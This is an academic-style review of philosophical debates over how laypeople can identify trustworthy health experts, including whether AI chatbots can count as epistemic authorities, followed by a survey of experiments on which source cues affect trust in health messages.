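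Anderson's advice to suspend judgment until there is a consensus would not have helped much either. A person deciding whether to volunteer for a trial has to say yes or no, and declining has the same effect as deciding that the critics are right.

Clark (2024), in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, points out that even the simpler checks can require inside knowledge. For example, a reader can't notice that a scientist is misrepresenting her opponents without knowing what they said. Most research also comes from groups rather than from one person whom a reader could look up. Clark cites a physics paper with 2,926 authors, and medical research can also involve very large teams. Checking every member would be impossible, and it would not show how well they worked together.

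The criteria can also conflict. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist, which ranks him near the top for expertise, but he came to deny that a virus causes AIDS. Anderson uses his theory as an example of a crackpot claim, but under her rule, such a claim counts against someone only on topics outside the field it concerns. Duesberg's theory would therefore count against him on some other topic. On AIDS, a layperson would have to rely mostly on the consensus against him.

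### Levy's objection

Levy (2024) is Anderson's most thorough critic, and his strongest objections also concern consensus. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, he agrees that the criteria are sensible and that people already use them, but denies that they can help someone who has no idea whom to trust or who trusts the wrong side. He argues that in long-running disputes, applying each criterion well requires the expertise that the novice lacks.

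Levy starts with debating skill. Goldman already considered smooth replies a weak sign of expertise, and Levy trusts them even less. He expects well-prepared debaters, including paid lobbyists, to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

Agreement among experts looks more promising because it is real evidence and easy to find out about. But shrewd dissenters concede that most experts disagree with them and attribute the majority view to groupthink. The novice then has to judge whether the experts are independent enough. Levy thinks this is harder than philosophers have assumed, because even good scientists depend heavily on one another. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The healthy amount of dependence varies between and within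 fields, so only an insider can tell when there is too much.

The remaining criteria run into similar trouble:

- Both sides can often produce impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his support to campaigns that spread doubt about established science.
- Both sides have interests. Critics of the consensus may take industry money, but mainstream scientists need grants and want prestige. Judging which pressure distorts research more requires knowing how the research works.
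- Experts dispute track records too. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while other evidence suggests that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If specialists can't agree on what happened, a novice can hardly use it to score their predictions.

Even a good result may prove little, as Levy's example of a car mechanic shows. If new brake pads work, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a patient can use a home monitor to confirm that her new tablets lower her blood pressure, but not that she needed them.

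Levy then compares novices with epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgment in fields other than their own. For example, a virologist who decides from his own reading whether lockdowns do more harm than good is unreliable on that question. Levy argues that if trained scientists are unreliable outside their fields, novices who judge between experts will be at least as unreliable. Knowing that someone reached a judgment in this way is a reason to doubt it.

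On his account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors, while someone who may be just as careful but trusts a college of natural healing comes to trust its graduates.

In an invented example, Anna checks whether an adviser has a medical licence, which 90% of reliable advisers and 30% of unreliable ones hold. Ben looks for a natural healing diploma, which 10% of reliable advisers and 40% of unreliable ones hold.

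Anna's likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

Ben's likelihood ratio = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

If Anna and Ben both start at even odds that an adviser is reliable, an adviser who passes Anna's check is 75% likely to be reliable, while one who passes Ben's is 20% likely to be. Both checked credentials, as Anderson and Goldman recommend. Telling Ben to check more carefully would make things worse, because he would find more people with the diploma.

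### How much of the criteria survives

Even if Levy's argument is right, the criteria are still useful in some cases. He is writing about disputes that persist, and he observes that a dispute tends not to last when a track record is obvious to everyone. His cases are therefore the ones that remain after the criteria have settled the easier ones. Many health decisions are easier. The capsule seller may have no credentials at all, and a viewer who trusts the medical register but hadn't thought to consult it could find that out by looking him up. Levy himself says that reminders to check credentials and financial interests are sometimes helpful.

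His argument is much stronger against using the criteria as a neutral procedure, one that would lead anyone to the better expert regardless of whom they trusted beforehand. Ben's case shows why the advice to check credentials does not provide such a procedure.

Even here, Levy may ask too much of the novice. The novice does not have to measure exactly how independent the experts are, since by Goldman's formula even partly independent agreement adds evidence. An accusation of groupthink is weak evidence by itself, since determined dissenters would make it whether or not it were true. But the novice still needs some reason to think that cardiologists who agree are more likely to be right than astrologers who agree. She probably got that reason from teachers, newspapers or her own doctor, so this reply also depends on whom she trusted earlier.

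Anderson could answer that people's motives are the problem. She cites an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants judged fictional authors with strong academic credentials. When an author said that global warming posed a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did so. The credentials were the same in both cases, so participants were not judging by credentials alone. Anderson takes this as a sign that values interfere with judgments of expertise.

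But the figures also fit Levy's account. If you are sure where your street is, it is reasonable to distrust a map that puts it somewhere else. The participants may have rated authors lower for contradicting what they were already sure of, and they presumably became sure of it by trusting someone.

The best reply to Levy is Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, though Grundmann also finds most of the criteria weak. He gives debating skill almost no weight and considers track records useful only in a few disciplines that make predictions laypeople can check. He relies mainly on agreement among experts, but recognizes that this is circular, because a layperson must already know who the experts are to tell whether they agree.

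Grundmann avoids the circle by using membership of the scientific community to identify experts. When science works properly, it admits people with training or talent, stays open to different positions, makes its members compete and rewards rigour. Laypeople can know this without knowing much science, so they can treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow the majority view among the relevant ones. They should stop deferring to a field if they learn, perhaps from journalists, that it has broken its own rules. Grundmann's examples include Lysenkoism, the doctrine that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists.

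This lets laypeople make one judgment about an institution instead of many about individuals. Clark doubts that judgment is safe, because peer review is fallible, funding can bias research, and pseudo-science can look like science. The tobacco industry paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking, and made its case by calling for open minds and further study.

Levy could also say that trust in science is the kind of prior trust he means, and Grundmann would largely agree, since he says that laypeople must start from it. The remaining question between them is whether someone without that trust could find good reasons for it. Goldman's track records may help more here than with individual experts. A patient can't score her cardiologist's predictions, but she can see that astronomers predict eclipses and that antibiotics cure infections. Levy accepts something close to this when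 he treats a whole field's bad track record as a clear sign of corruption. However, a good record in one field does not automatically make another trustworthy, and nutrition research has no success as impressive as predicting eclipses.

### Guerrero, Brennan and Nguyen

Other philosophers fall somewhere between Anderson and Levy. According to Clark, Alexander Guerrero separates four questions for the novice: whether a scientist is an expert, whether she is more of an expert than her rival, whether she is sincere, and whether her testimony is reliable. Separating them is useful because a patient may be able to answer only some of them, such as when she can establish that two doctors are both cardiologists but not which is better. Guerrero is also sceptical about some of the evidence. Levy draws on him to argue that polished rebuttals don't show expertise and that both sides have incentives,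 and Clark cites his warning that people remember and record successes selectively.

Johnny Brennan thinks novices should examine their own judgment as well as the experts. Biases and gaps in their knowledge can lead them to misapply good criteria, and noticing how they choose may help them choose better. For example, a patient could ask herself whether she would have found her doctor's credentials as impressive if he had recommended the opposite treatment. That question seems well suited to the bias that Anderson worries about, but it helps less when someone simply lacks information. Brennan discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate, and asks how a novice could know that Happer is outside his field. Levy replies that the case is harder than Brennan realises, because climate science needs physicists. Clark credits the philosopher Jamie Watson with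 a practical objection. Examining your own judgment takes considerable humility to begin with, so the people who most need to do it may be the least likely to try.

C. Thi Nguyen argues that whether laypeople can identify experts depends on the field. In some fields, outsiders can test the experts, as when an engineer's bridge stays up. Other fields have no such test and no link to a field that has one, so only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen calls these cognitive islands. He doesn't think novices are helpless there, but they have to rely on their own poor judgment to choose a teacher. A bad teacher makes their judgment worse, which leads them to choose more bad teachers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

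Anyone can see whether a broken arm heals, so medicine as a whole is not an island in Nguyen's sense. Preventive treatment comes closer, because patients can't see it working. A patient who has listened to supplement sellers for ten years may be worse at recognizing a sound argument about supplements than when she began. If Nguyen is right, Anderson's optimism is more justified for surgeons than for advisers on long-term prevention.

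### Whether an AI system can be an expert or an authority

All these philosophers had human experts in mind, but patients can now ask a chatbot the same questions. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert, and whether it can be an epistemic authority, which is a source whose word deserves special weight because it is in a much better position to get things right. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that expertise and epistemic authority don't coincide even among humans. On one common view, authority is relative to the listener, while expertise also requires meeting an absolute standard. For example, a nursing student could be an authority on insulin for her grandfather without being an expert.

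*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, because expertise requires a relation to understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. The paper also argues that a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds that the paper allows AI alone only weak authority in certain contexts.

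The argument depends on whether experts must understand their field, and Grundmann denies that they must. He counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, even though Ramanujan found correct solutions to many hard problems without proofs. In Grundmann's definition, an expert has more evidence than most people, reasons better from it, and is reliable enough as a result. This definition still excludes some reliable sources. Grundmann imagines Max, who is not a mathematician but can answer any question about mathematics, nearly always correctly, because his friend Andrew, a great mathematician, tells him the answers.

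A chatbot that only looked up a guideline and repeated it would resemble Max. A system that finds tumours in scans more accurately than doctors is harder to dismiss, because nobody is giving it the answers. Whether it meets Grundmann's definition depends on whether its calculations count as reasoning from evidence, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Max's friends have less reason to care whether he is an expert, because they would be foolish to ignore his answers just because he isn't one.

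Rico Hauswald defines authority by what a source can do for people. On his view, an authority has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so some AI systems can qualify without having beliefs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees and asks how much weight users should give AI output. One answer, preemptionism, is that the authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion makes you less accurate.

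Suppose an AI system gives a patient 100 answers to yes-or-no questions and 90 are right. If she overrules it on ten questions at random, she will on average spoil nine right answers and correct one wrong one, leaving her with 82. But suppose that on eight of the questions she had forgotten to mention a relevant fact, such as another drug she takes, and that six of those eight answers are wrong. If she overrules the system on exactly those eight, she corrects six answers and spoils two:

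90 + 6 − 2 = 94

Lange favours weighing the output together with the user's other reasons. By default, his user defers to a system with proven reliability, but she withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of these situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
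- she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

In practice this is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because a user who finds no exception defers. The exceptions also differ in how easily a layperson can use them. A patient knows better than anyone which drugs she takes. She may be able to find out that her doctor disagrees with the chatbot, but not always whether he is as reliable. Judging the limits of a system's validation and its pattern of errors takes specialist knowledge, so she has to trust someone else about these, as Levy would expect. Lange also thinks few current AI systems would easily meet his standards for authority. In his view, systems for reading medical images come closest if they have a narrow purpose and thorough clinical testing.

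The latest dispute is over whether patients' trust in doctors is a good model for trust in AI. Patients can't follow their doctors' reasoning, and many AI systems work in ways nobody can fully follow. Ross (2022) uses the relation between laypeople and experts as a model for opaque AI. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, objects to arguments of this kind. He argues that although experts and AI systems are both somewhat opaque, this doesn't entitle non-experts to treat them as equivalent black boxes and trust both blindly. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that a system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede holds that relying on AI is justified differently from relying on either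 instruments or experts.

Boisseau is right that opacity alone justifies nothing, since a fortune teller is opaque too. Doctors and AI systems are also opaque in different ways. A patient can't follow his doctor's reasoning, but her colleagues can, and they can tell him if it is bad. Koskinen makes a related point about research in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists normally cope with what they don't understand by trusting a colleague who does, but with some AI systems there is no such colleague. *Of opaque oracles* responds with the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can reasonably rely on it because trustworthy people have tested how often it is right, even if nobody can say exactly how it reaches its predictions. If that is correct, a patient can reasonably rely on a chatbot that nobody understands,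 but only if honest and competent people have tested it.

### Which evidence a layperson could gather about a machine

Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, argument is probably the weakest when the adviser is a machine. A chatbot can produce a quick, orderly reply to almost any objection, whether or not its original answer was right. Lange notes that AI systems also lack signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. A layperson can learn almost nothing from a chatbot's fluency, though she can still catch it contradicting itself.

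A patient can easily find answers that agree, but it is hard for her to judge what their agreement shows. Asking the same chatbot five times is a little like asking Barnett's chicken sexers, who all use one method. Two chatbots from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, and a patient cannot tell how much their errors overlap. If her pharmacist did not consult a chatbot, agreement between the pharmacist and a chatbot is better evidence.

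Interests are easier to investigate. A program has no financial interests of its own, but the company that runs it does. A patient can often find out whether the company also sells supplements or takes money from advertisers, though she can't see whether those interests have affected a particular answer.

An AI system could have a better-tested track record than a doctor, because researchers can give the same system thousands of questions with known answers, which would be impractical with a doctor. But a high score on exam questions may not carry over to a frightened person's incomplete account of her chest pain, and the company may have changed the system since the test. The patient's own experience is a poor substitute for testing. Levy observes that anyone can tell when ChatGPT breaks down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. However, a patient could easily miss a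 wrong dose in a well-written paragraph.

The patient can't run the large tests herself, so she depends on appraisals by regulators, hospitals or independent researchers. For machines, Goldman's track records and appraisals are therefore nearly the same thing, and the patient mainly has to decide which testers to believe. She already does something similar when she trusts a medical school to have examined her doctor.

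Conceptual analysis can't show whether patients look for any of this. Anderson and Levy both make assumptions about how people choose experts, and neither can confirm them by argument. The likelihood ratios in the examples are also unconfirmed, because the percentages behind them are invented. To replace those percentages with real ones, researchers have to find out which cues change people's minds and count how often those cues accompany good and bad advice.

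## Experiments that vary who speaks and how

To find out which cues change people's minds, researchers usually attribute one health message to different speakers, or change its wording, and compare the average ratings. Teams use different scales, so converting the results to Cohen's d makes them easier to compare. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group 56% of the time when d is 0.2, and 71% of the time when it is 0.8.

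### Credentials and opinions

In a 2026 online experiment in French, 1,984 people read about either a new vaccine against colon cancer or a new X-ray test for heart attack risk. They were told that the product was safe and effective and asked to take this as true. They then read what a commentator had said about it in a live broadcast. The commentator was a journalist, a doctor or the whole community of doctors, and was against the product, neutral, in favour or strongly in favour. Each participant saw one combination and answered on scales from −100 to 100.

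Participants trusted the community of doctors more than a single doctor, and a doctor more than a journalist. They also trusted supporters of the product more than neutral commentators, and neutral commentators more than opponents. Strong support earned no more trust than mild support. But trusting a commentator was very different from acting on the commentator's opinion. The table shows how much of the variation in answers each factor explains once the other is set aside, calculated from the published test statistics.

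| What participants rated | Explained by who commented | Explained by the commentator's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the commentator's opinion | 16% | 25% |
| View of the product | 0.3% (not significant) | 1.8% |
| Willingness to use the product | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.6% |

A doctor's title therefore made people trust the commentator much more but did not detectably change what they thought of the product. The commentator's opinion had a small effect on willingness, which the researchers found only for the vaccine when they analysed the two products separately. One reason for these small effects is that participants already had an assurance that the product worked, so the commentator had little to add. Someone watching a man in a white coat recommend a capsule has no such assurance and might rely on him more.

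Participants also rated commentators as more expert when they favoured the product. In the experiment that Anderson cites, people similarly judged equally qualified authors by their position on global warming. The judgement was more clearly reasonable here, because participants had been told to accept that the product was good and so had reason to think that commentators who rejected it were mistaken.

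At the end, the researchers asked participants how much expertise and assertiveness influence people in real life, and how much they should. For expertise, the two averages differed by only 0.11 on a five-point scale, and the most common view was that it should matter "a lot". For assertiveness, the gap was 0.9. The most common answers were that it influences people a lot and that it should not influence them at all. Participants may have overestimated its influence, since strong support earned no more trust than mild support. The experiment didn't test whether forceful opposition works better than mild opposition, because its only negative statement was forceful.

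The sample was an unusual group of unpaid volunteers recruited through posts on social media and mailing lists. Among the 1,754 who described themselves, 85% were women, the average age was 29, and 42% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Another 620 people started but did not finish. Only 768 people completed the vaccine version, compared with 1,216 for the X-ray test, possibly because people wary of vaccines gave up. If so, the vaccine results leave out many of the people health authorities most want to reach.

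Laura Crosswell, a health communication researcher at the University of Nevada, Reno, compared just three speakers in an experiment that Lawal describes in *Research Review*. Participants read the same blog post about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, under the name of a doctor, a blogger or an actress. They trusted the doctor significantly more than the blogger or the actress. Crosswell had expected the blogger to do best, since much research suggests that people online prefer their peers.

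Crosswell also tracked participants' eyes. Those who looked longer at the doctor's credentials trusted her more, while those who looked longer at the actress's trusted her less. Looking longer did not directly make the post seem more credible. Since participants chose where to look, it is hard to know whether the longer look or the level of trust came first. Someone who already doubts that an actress knows about vaccines might well look longer at her credentials.

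Across many experiments, experts have a small and unreliable advantage. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health*, combined 16 results from ten papers that compared experts with ordinary users on social media. Experts were more persuasive by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). Organisations such as health agencies did not differ significantly from individual experts.

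Results varied very widely around the average, and about 95% of the variation between experiments reflected real differences rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that in a new setting, the true effect could lie anywhere from about half a standard deviation against the expert to almost a full one in the expert's favour. For example, 956 Americans who watched a TikTok video about depression and suicide found a clinical psychologist in business casual clothes less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom. In another experiment in the review, 272 Americans found a doctor more credible on vaccination than a student of English literature.

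Simmonds and colleagues found some evidence that a professional title helps only when other cues are consistent with it. In an experiment with 63 people, a doctor's tweets about weight loss were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the account had many followers, but less persuasive if it had few. In another experiment, with 354 people, an expert who recommended HIV testing did worse than a nonexpert if the recommended service wasn't available. Two other papers looked for similar patterns but did not find them.

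The review suggests several reasons why experts have so little advantage. Readers may not notice who is speaking. They may value the experience of other patients, who know what living with a disease is like. Or they may doubt that the speaker is an expert. This doubt has become more reasonable, at least on X, formerly Twitter. The platform used to give its verification badge to notable accounts whose identity it had checked, but in 2022 it began selling the badge to anyone with a confirmed phone number. The sale made the badge more common among unreliable speakers, which lowered its likelihood ratio as evidence of reliability.

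Experts' influence also depends on whether people pass their messages on. In the review's 17 comparisons of sharing, people shared experts' posts more often in seven and nonexperts' posts more often in four. The other six showed no difference.

### Prior beliefs, authors and evidence

Most of these experiments used the same text for every speaker, so they can't show whether readers pay more attention to the speaker or to the content. Kuutila, Kiili and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing complexities when adult readers engage in the credibility evaluation*, varied both. They generated 840 short social media posts that made accurate or inaccurate claims about vaccines, vitamin D, fish oil, processed meat and healthy food. Each post's author was a professor of medicine, a nurse educator, a lifestyle blogger or a parent, and the people in the profile photographs varied in gender and ethnicity.

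The posts also gave different kinds of evidence. A post that called processed meat a major health hazard might cite research (a review of studies), testimony (the World Health Organization's classification of the meat as a cause of cancer), consensus (how people on a balanced diet feel) or personal experience (the author's own alarming test results). Inaccurate posts never cited research, because the team used only real findings.

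844 people stated their own beliefs on each topic, then each rated the credibility of up to ten posts on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 8,380 ratings. The table shows the gaps as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | Accurate posts | Inaccurate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's beliefs fully agree or fully disagree with the post | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Professor or parent | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Professor or nurse | 0.16 | 0.04 |
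| Most and least credible type of evidence | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Female or male author | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Readers' own beliefs had the largest effect on how credible they found a post, followed by the author's expertise. The type of evidence mattered little, though readers found accurate posts that cited an authority slightly more credible than accurate posts that cited research. The author's gender and ethnicity had no significant effect.

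The posts also differed in accuracy, so the experiment shows how well readers could tell true claims from false ones. On average, readers rated accurate posts 4.25 and inaccurate posts 3.65, a gap of 0.60 points. They rated the professor's posts 4.40 and the parent's 3.56, a gap of 0.84, so the name on a post made more difference than whether it was true. A professor's name also made false claims more credible, so readers who relied on it would over-trust any professor who was wrong.

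The small effect of evidence supports only limited conclusions, because each post had room for just one sentence of it, and being told that "the study review" found something gives a reader little to evaluate. The study's version of consensus was also weak, since it appealed to what people in general do or feel and never mentioned agreement among experts. The researchers measured prior beliefs instead of assigning them, so the effect of those beliefs may reflect other differences between people who consider vaccines safe and people who don't.

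The researchers recruited half of the participants through Prolific, mostly from Britain, and half through Toloka, mostly from Russia. The Toloka group rated both accurate and inaccurate posts as more credible than the Prolific group did (d = 0.38 and 0.57, respectively). This gap is about as large as the difference between having a professor and a parent as the source, so results from one country may not apply in another.

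### Enthusiasm, confidence and closeness

How a speaker talks can affect trust more than who employs him. In the forum-post experiment by König and Jucks, a man answered a woman's question about brain scanning. In the enthusiastic version, he also called the method "ingenious" and one result "simply groundbreaking", and said that another amazed him again and again. The psychologists had expected this to make him seem more trustworthy, partly because enthusiastic teachers get good results.

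Although the speaker presented the same facts, enthusiasm instead lowered the credibility of his information from 5.11 to 4.48 and his perceived expertise from 5.44 to 4.90 on seven-point scales, both medium effects (d of about 0.5). It also raised his rating for manipulativeness from 2.70 to 3.85, a large effect (d of nearly 1).

Whether he worked for a university or an industry lobby made much less difference. Participants considered the lobbyist slightly more manipulative (d of about 0.2), but equally knowledgeable and no less credible. Of the participants, 86% correctly remembered his employer, so they hadn't simply missed the information.

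Enthusiasm lowered the scientist's ratings more than the lobbyist's. The scientist's integrity rating fell from 4.79 to 4.28 and his benevolence rating from 4.50 to 3.93, while the lobbyist's ratings hardly changed. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be objective and lobbyists to promote something. Another possible reason is that the woman had asked her question in a neutral tone, which made an enthusiastic answer seem out of place. All the participants were students in Germany, so the result may not hold for older people or in other countries. The enthusiastic version also contained about ten enthusiastic remarks, so the result may not apply to a doctor who is merely cheerful.

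Speakers who spread health misinformation also commonly claim to be persecuted, saying that governments, the media and online platforms are suppressing their discoveries. The experiment in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* tested pseudoscientific claims about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified organisms with and without such accusations, and found that the accusations generally had limited effects.

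Confidence can help a speaker until people learn that he was wrong. The classic evidence comes from two experiments on courtroom testimony, published by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in 2007, in which people judged witnesses who differed in how sure they were. A mistake hurt witnesses more if they had been confident about it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. The researchers concluded that people care about calibration, meaning whether someone is confident only when he is right.

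That is a sensible way to judge a speaker, but it works only if the listener learns of the mistake. The people judging the witnesses were told about the errors, whereas someone who buys a capsule from a very confident seller may never find out that it does nothing. Confidence is therefore less risky for someone selling health products than for a witness in court.

People also listen to those they know. Li and Shi (2025), in *Who do we follow online?*, showed 810 participants a short post about either fasting for 16 hours a day or the best time to exercise, and asked them to imagine that it came from a source such as a parent, friend, colleague, doctor, health influencer or news agency. Participants were 11 to 16 percentage points more likely to say they would follow the advice if it came from a parent, friend or colleague than if it came from another source. If about half of all participants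 said they would follow it, this would be a d of roughly 0.3.

The main reason seems to be that people dislike being told what to do by strangers. Li and Shi measured reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be manipulating them. They estimated that lower reactance accounted for about 7 points of the advantage, and higher credibility for about 3. These estimates are less certain than the advantage itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the source but not the irritation.

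The experiment doesn't show that people prefer a friend's advice to a doctor's. Li and Shi pooled doctors with influencers and news agencies, so the group's poor result could be due to the influencers. The stakes were low, since exercising at the wrong time of day does very little harm. The friend's advantage might disappear if the question were whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets. Participants also only had to imagine the source and say what they intended to do.

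### Consensus among doctors

In the French experiment, participants trusted the community of doctors more than any individual, but that didn't make them significantly more willing to use the product. A trial in the Czech Republic tested a more specific message. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. But in a nationally representative sample of 2,101 people, 90% underestimated that share, and the most common guess was that only half of doctors trusted the vaccines.

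The researchers told a random part of the sample the true figure and then followed everyone for nine months. Those who were told it became about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, or about one extra vaccination for every 25 people informed, and the difference lasted. The effect is small, but the information cost almost nothing to provide, and the study measured whether people got vaccinated rather than how they rated a speaker.

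The message worked by correcting a mistaken belief about doctors' opinions, which laypeople can check more easily than claims about vaccines. Its effect fits Goldman's analysis, which gives near-unanimity much more weight than a narrow majority. But the doctors' opinions were probably not independent, since most would have relied on the same trials and official recommendations.

The approach depends on the public underestimating the consensus. Telling people that 90% of doctors trust a vaccine should do little where they already believe that most doctors do. Reporting doctors' views could also backfire if doctors are more divided than people think.

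### Conflicts of interest, qualifications and past errors

In other experiments, participants meet a source who looks reputable and then learn something discrediting. Swire-Thompson, Kilgallen and colleagues (2024), in *Discrediting Health Disinformation Sources*, invented Dr Sarah Smith, a bestselling author on cancer with degrees from Harvard and Berkeley. After participants rated her, some learned that her degrees were in English literature and anthropology and that she had never published in an academic journal. Others read corrections of four false statements she had made, for example that fluoride in water can cause cancer. A control group read about her running and French cooking.

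This information explained 47% of the variation in how much the ratings of her trustworthiness and expertise changed in the first experiment, with 301 Americans, and 42% in the second, with 601. Both are very large effects. In the first experiment, her lack of qualifications lowered the ratings more than her false statements did. In the second, it lowered the expertise ratings more, but the trustworthiness ratings by about the same amount. Participants who read about both rated her lowest, but they did not believe her other false claims any less than participants who read about only one.

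The third experiment was the only one to include a conflict of interest, and it concerned vaccines instead of cancer. The source, also invented, was Dr George Davis, a bestselling author. About half of the 720 participants were vaccinated against COVID-19 and the rest were not. Some read that his degrees were in English literature and in media and journalism, and others that he had made false statements. Another group read that he took large sums from a lobby against vaccine mandates in schools, and that he owned 85% of a company that sold treatments for "vaccine injuries" and could earn him up to $2 million a year.

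All the interventions reduced belief in Davis's uncorrected false claims about the vaccines. Telling participants about his lack of qualifications worked better than telling them about his conflict of interest, although the researchers had predicted the reverse. The effects on belief were much smaller than the effects on his reputation. What participants had read explained 22% of the relevant variation in how his ratings changed over time, compared with 6% for belief in his claims.

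A week later, both vaccinated and unvaccinated participants who had read about his conflict of interest still found him less trustworthy than the control group did, but their belief in his claims was no longer significantly lower. Only the information about his qualifications still affected belief, and only among the vaccinated.

Vaccinated and unvaccinated participants differed most in their response to the corrections. These considerably lowered vaccinated participants' ratings of Davis but had no detectable effect on unvaccinated participants' ratings. Information about his qualifications and business interests damaged his reputation in both groups.

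Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, also tested conflicts of interest. In their first experiment, 292 Americans read invented news stories, including one in which a researcher said that a blood pressure drug relieved menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then called this false, revealed that the researcher had undisclosed funding from the drug's maker, or did both. Participants later answered questions such as whether health insurance should cover the drug for menopause.

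Correcting the false information and pointing out its source's conflict of interest both made participants rely on it less. The correction explained 35% of the variation and the conflict of interest explained 23%, and combining them worked best. Only one of the five stories was about a treatment; the others included a closed restaurant and a cancelled concert. Participants also answered after only a minute's break, so the experiment didn't measure what they would have believed a week later. In a second experiment, pointing out a source's poor track record also reduced reliance on the false information, but less when the source was a news outlet than when it was a person.

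These studies conflict on whether attacks on a speaker's competence work. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Barnes and colleagues, in which accusing a scientist of fabricating data or having a conflict of interest reduced belief in his claims as much as challenging the claims directly. Calling him sloppy or saying that his university had low standards had no effect. The attacks on Smith and Davis were more damaging because they showed that neither had any training in the field, whereas a cancer researcher accused of sloppiness still has relevant training.

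A similar difference may explain why the lobbyist on the German forum lost so little trust. He named his employer and left readers to work out what it implied, while the participants who learned about Davis read exactly who paid him and how much he stood to earn. People seem to take a speaker's interests seriously when someone explains them, but don't necessarily infer them from a job title.

### Ranking the cues

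The ranking below is based on the size and consistency of the effects. The order in the middle is uncertain because the evidence for several cues comes from one experiment.

| Cue | Size of effect | Consistency | Does Goldman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The message fits what the reader believes | d of 0.71 to 1.17 on credibility | Found for accurate and inaccurate posts by Kuutila and colleagues, with a similar pattern in the French experiment | No |
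| 2. Someone shows that the speaker has no relevant qualifications | Very large on ratings of the speaker, much smaller on belief | All three experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, but milder attacks on competence failed elsewhere | Yes, as credentials |
| 3. Someone explains the speaker's conflict of interest | Large on ratings of the speaker, varied on belief | Several experiments agree, but the effect on belief faded within a week in the one delayed test | Yes |
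| 4. Enthusiastic wording | d of about 0.5 to 1, lowering trust | One experiment | No |
| 5. The speaker has an expert title | d of 0.2 on average | Many experiments with very mixed results | Yes, if the credentials are sound |
| 6. The speaker is a friend, relative or colleague | 11 to 16 percentage points on intentions | One experiment with a mixed comparison group | No |
| 7. Most doctors agree | About 4 percentage points on vaccination | One trial, with an effect that lasted nine months | Yes, if their opinions are partly independent |
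| 8. The type of evidence | d of at most 0.28 | Small for both accurate and inaccurate posts | Only if the reader can judge it |

The table can make the effect of consensus look less important than it is, because that effect was measured in actual vaccinations, while nearly all the other figures come from rating scales. The French experiment shows how much smaller an effect can be on willingness than on trust, even before anyone has to act. An effect of four percentage points on actual vaccinations could therefore matter more than a much larger effect on how people rate a doctor.

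Effect sizes also depend on how extreme the researchers made each cue. Davis's business was worth millions, while the German lobbyist only mentioned his employer, so interests could seem decisive or hardly matter depending on which case one considers. Likewise, the effect of prior beliefs comes from comparing people at opposite ends of a scale. The gap between those who agreed slightly and those who disagreed slightly was smaller.

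Rating scales also prompt participants to think about the speaker. People scrolling through videos rarely stop to rate a speaker's integrity, and being asked to do so may make them look for his title or remember his employer. If people often overlook who is speaking, as Simmonds and colleagues suspect, these experiments may overstate how much credentials matter in everyday life. Some participants may also give the answer that seems sensible, presumably that doctors know more than actresses.

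Most of the experiments showed participants an unfamiliar speaker once. Real audiences may watch the same supplement seller every day for a year. He could come to feel like a friend, which would make viewers more likely to trust him, but they would also have time to notice that he keeps changing his story. A single exposure can't show which happens more often, or why people start following him. It also can't show how patients judge a doctor they may have known for decades.

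Missing qualifications and conflicts of interest had strong effects, and people should respond to them, as Goldman recommends. But in these experiments, the researchers supplied that information, and nobody defended Smith or Davis. A viewer at home has to find out for herself what subject a doctorate is in or who owns a company, and the seller can respond to criticism. When participants knew only a title or an employer, the effects were mostly weak or inconsistent.

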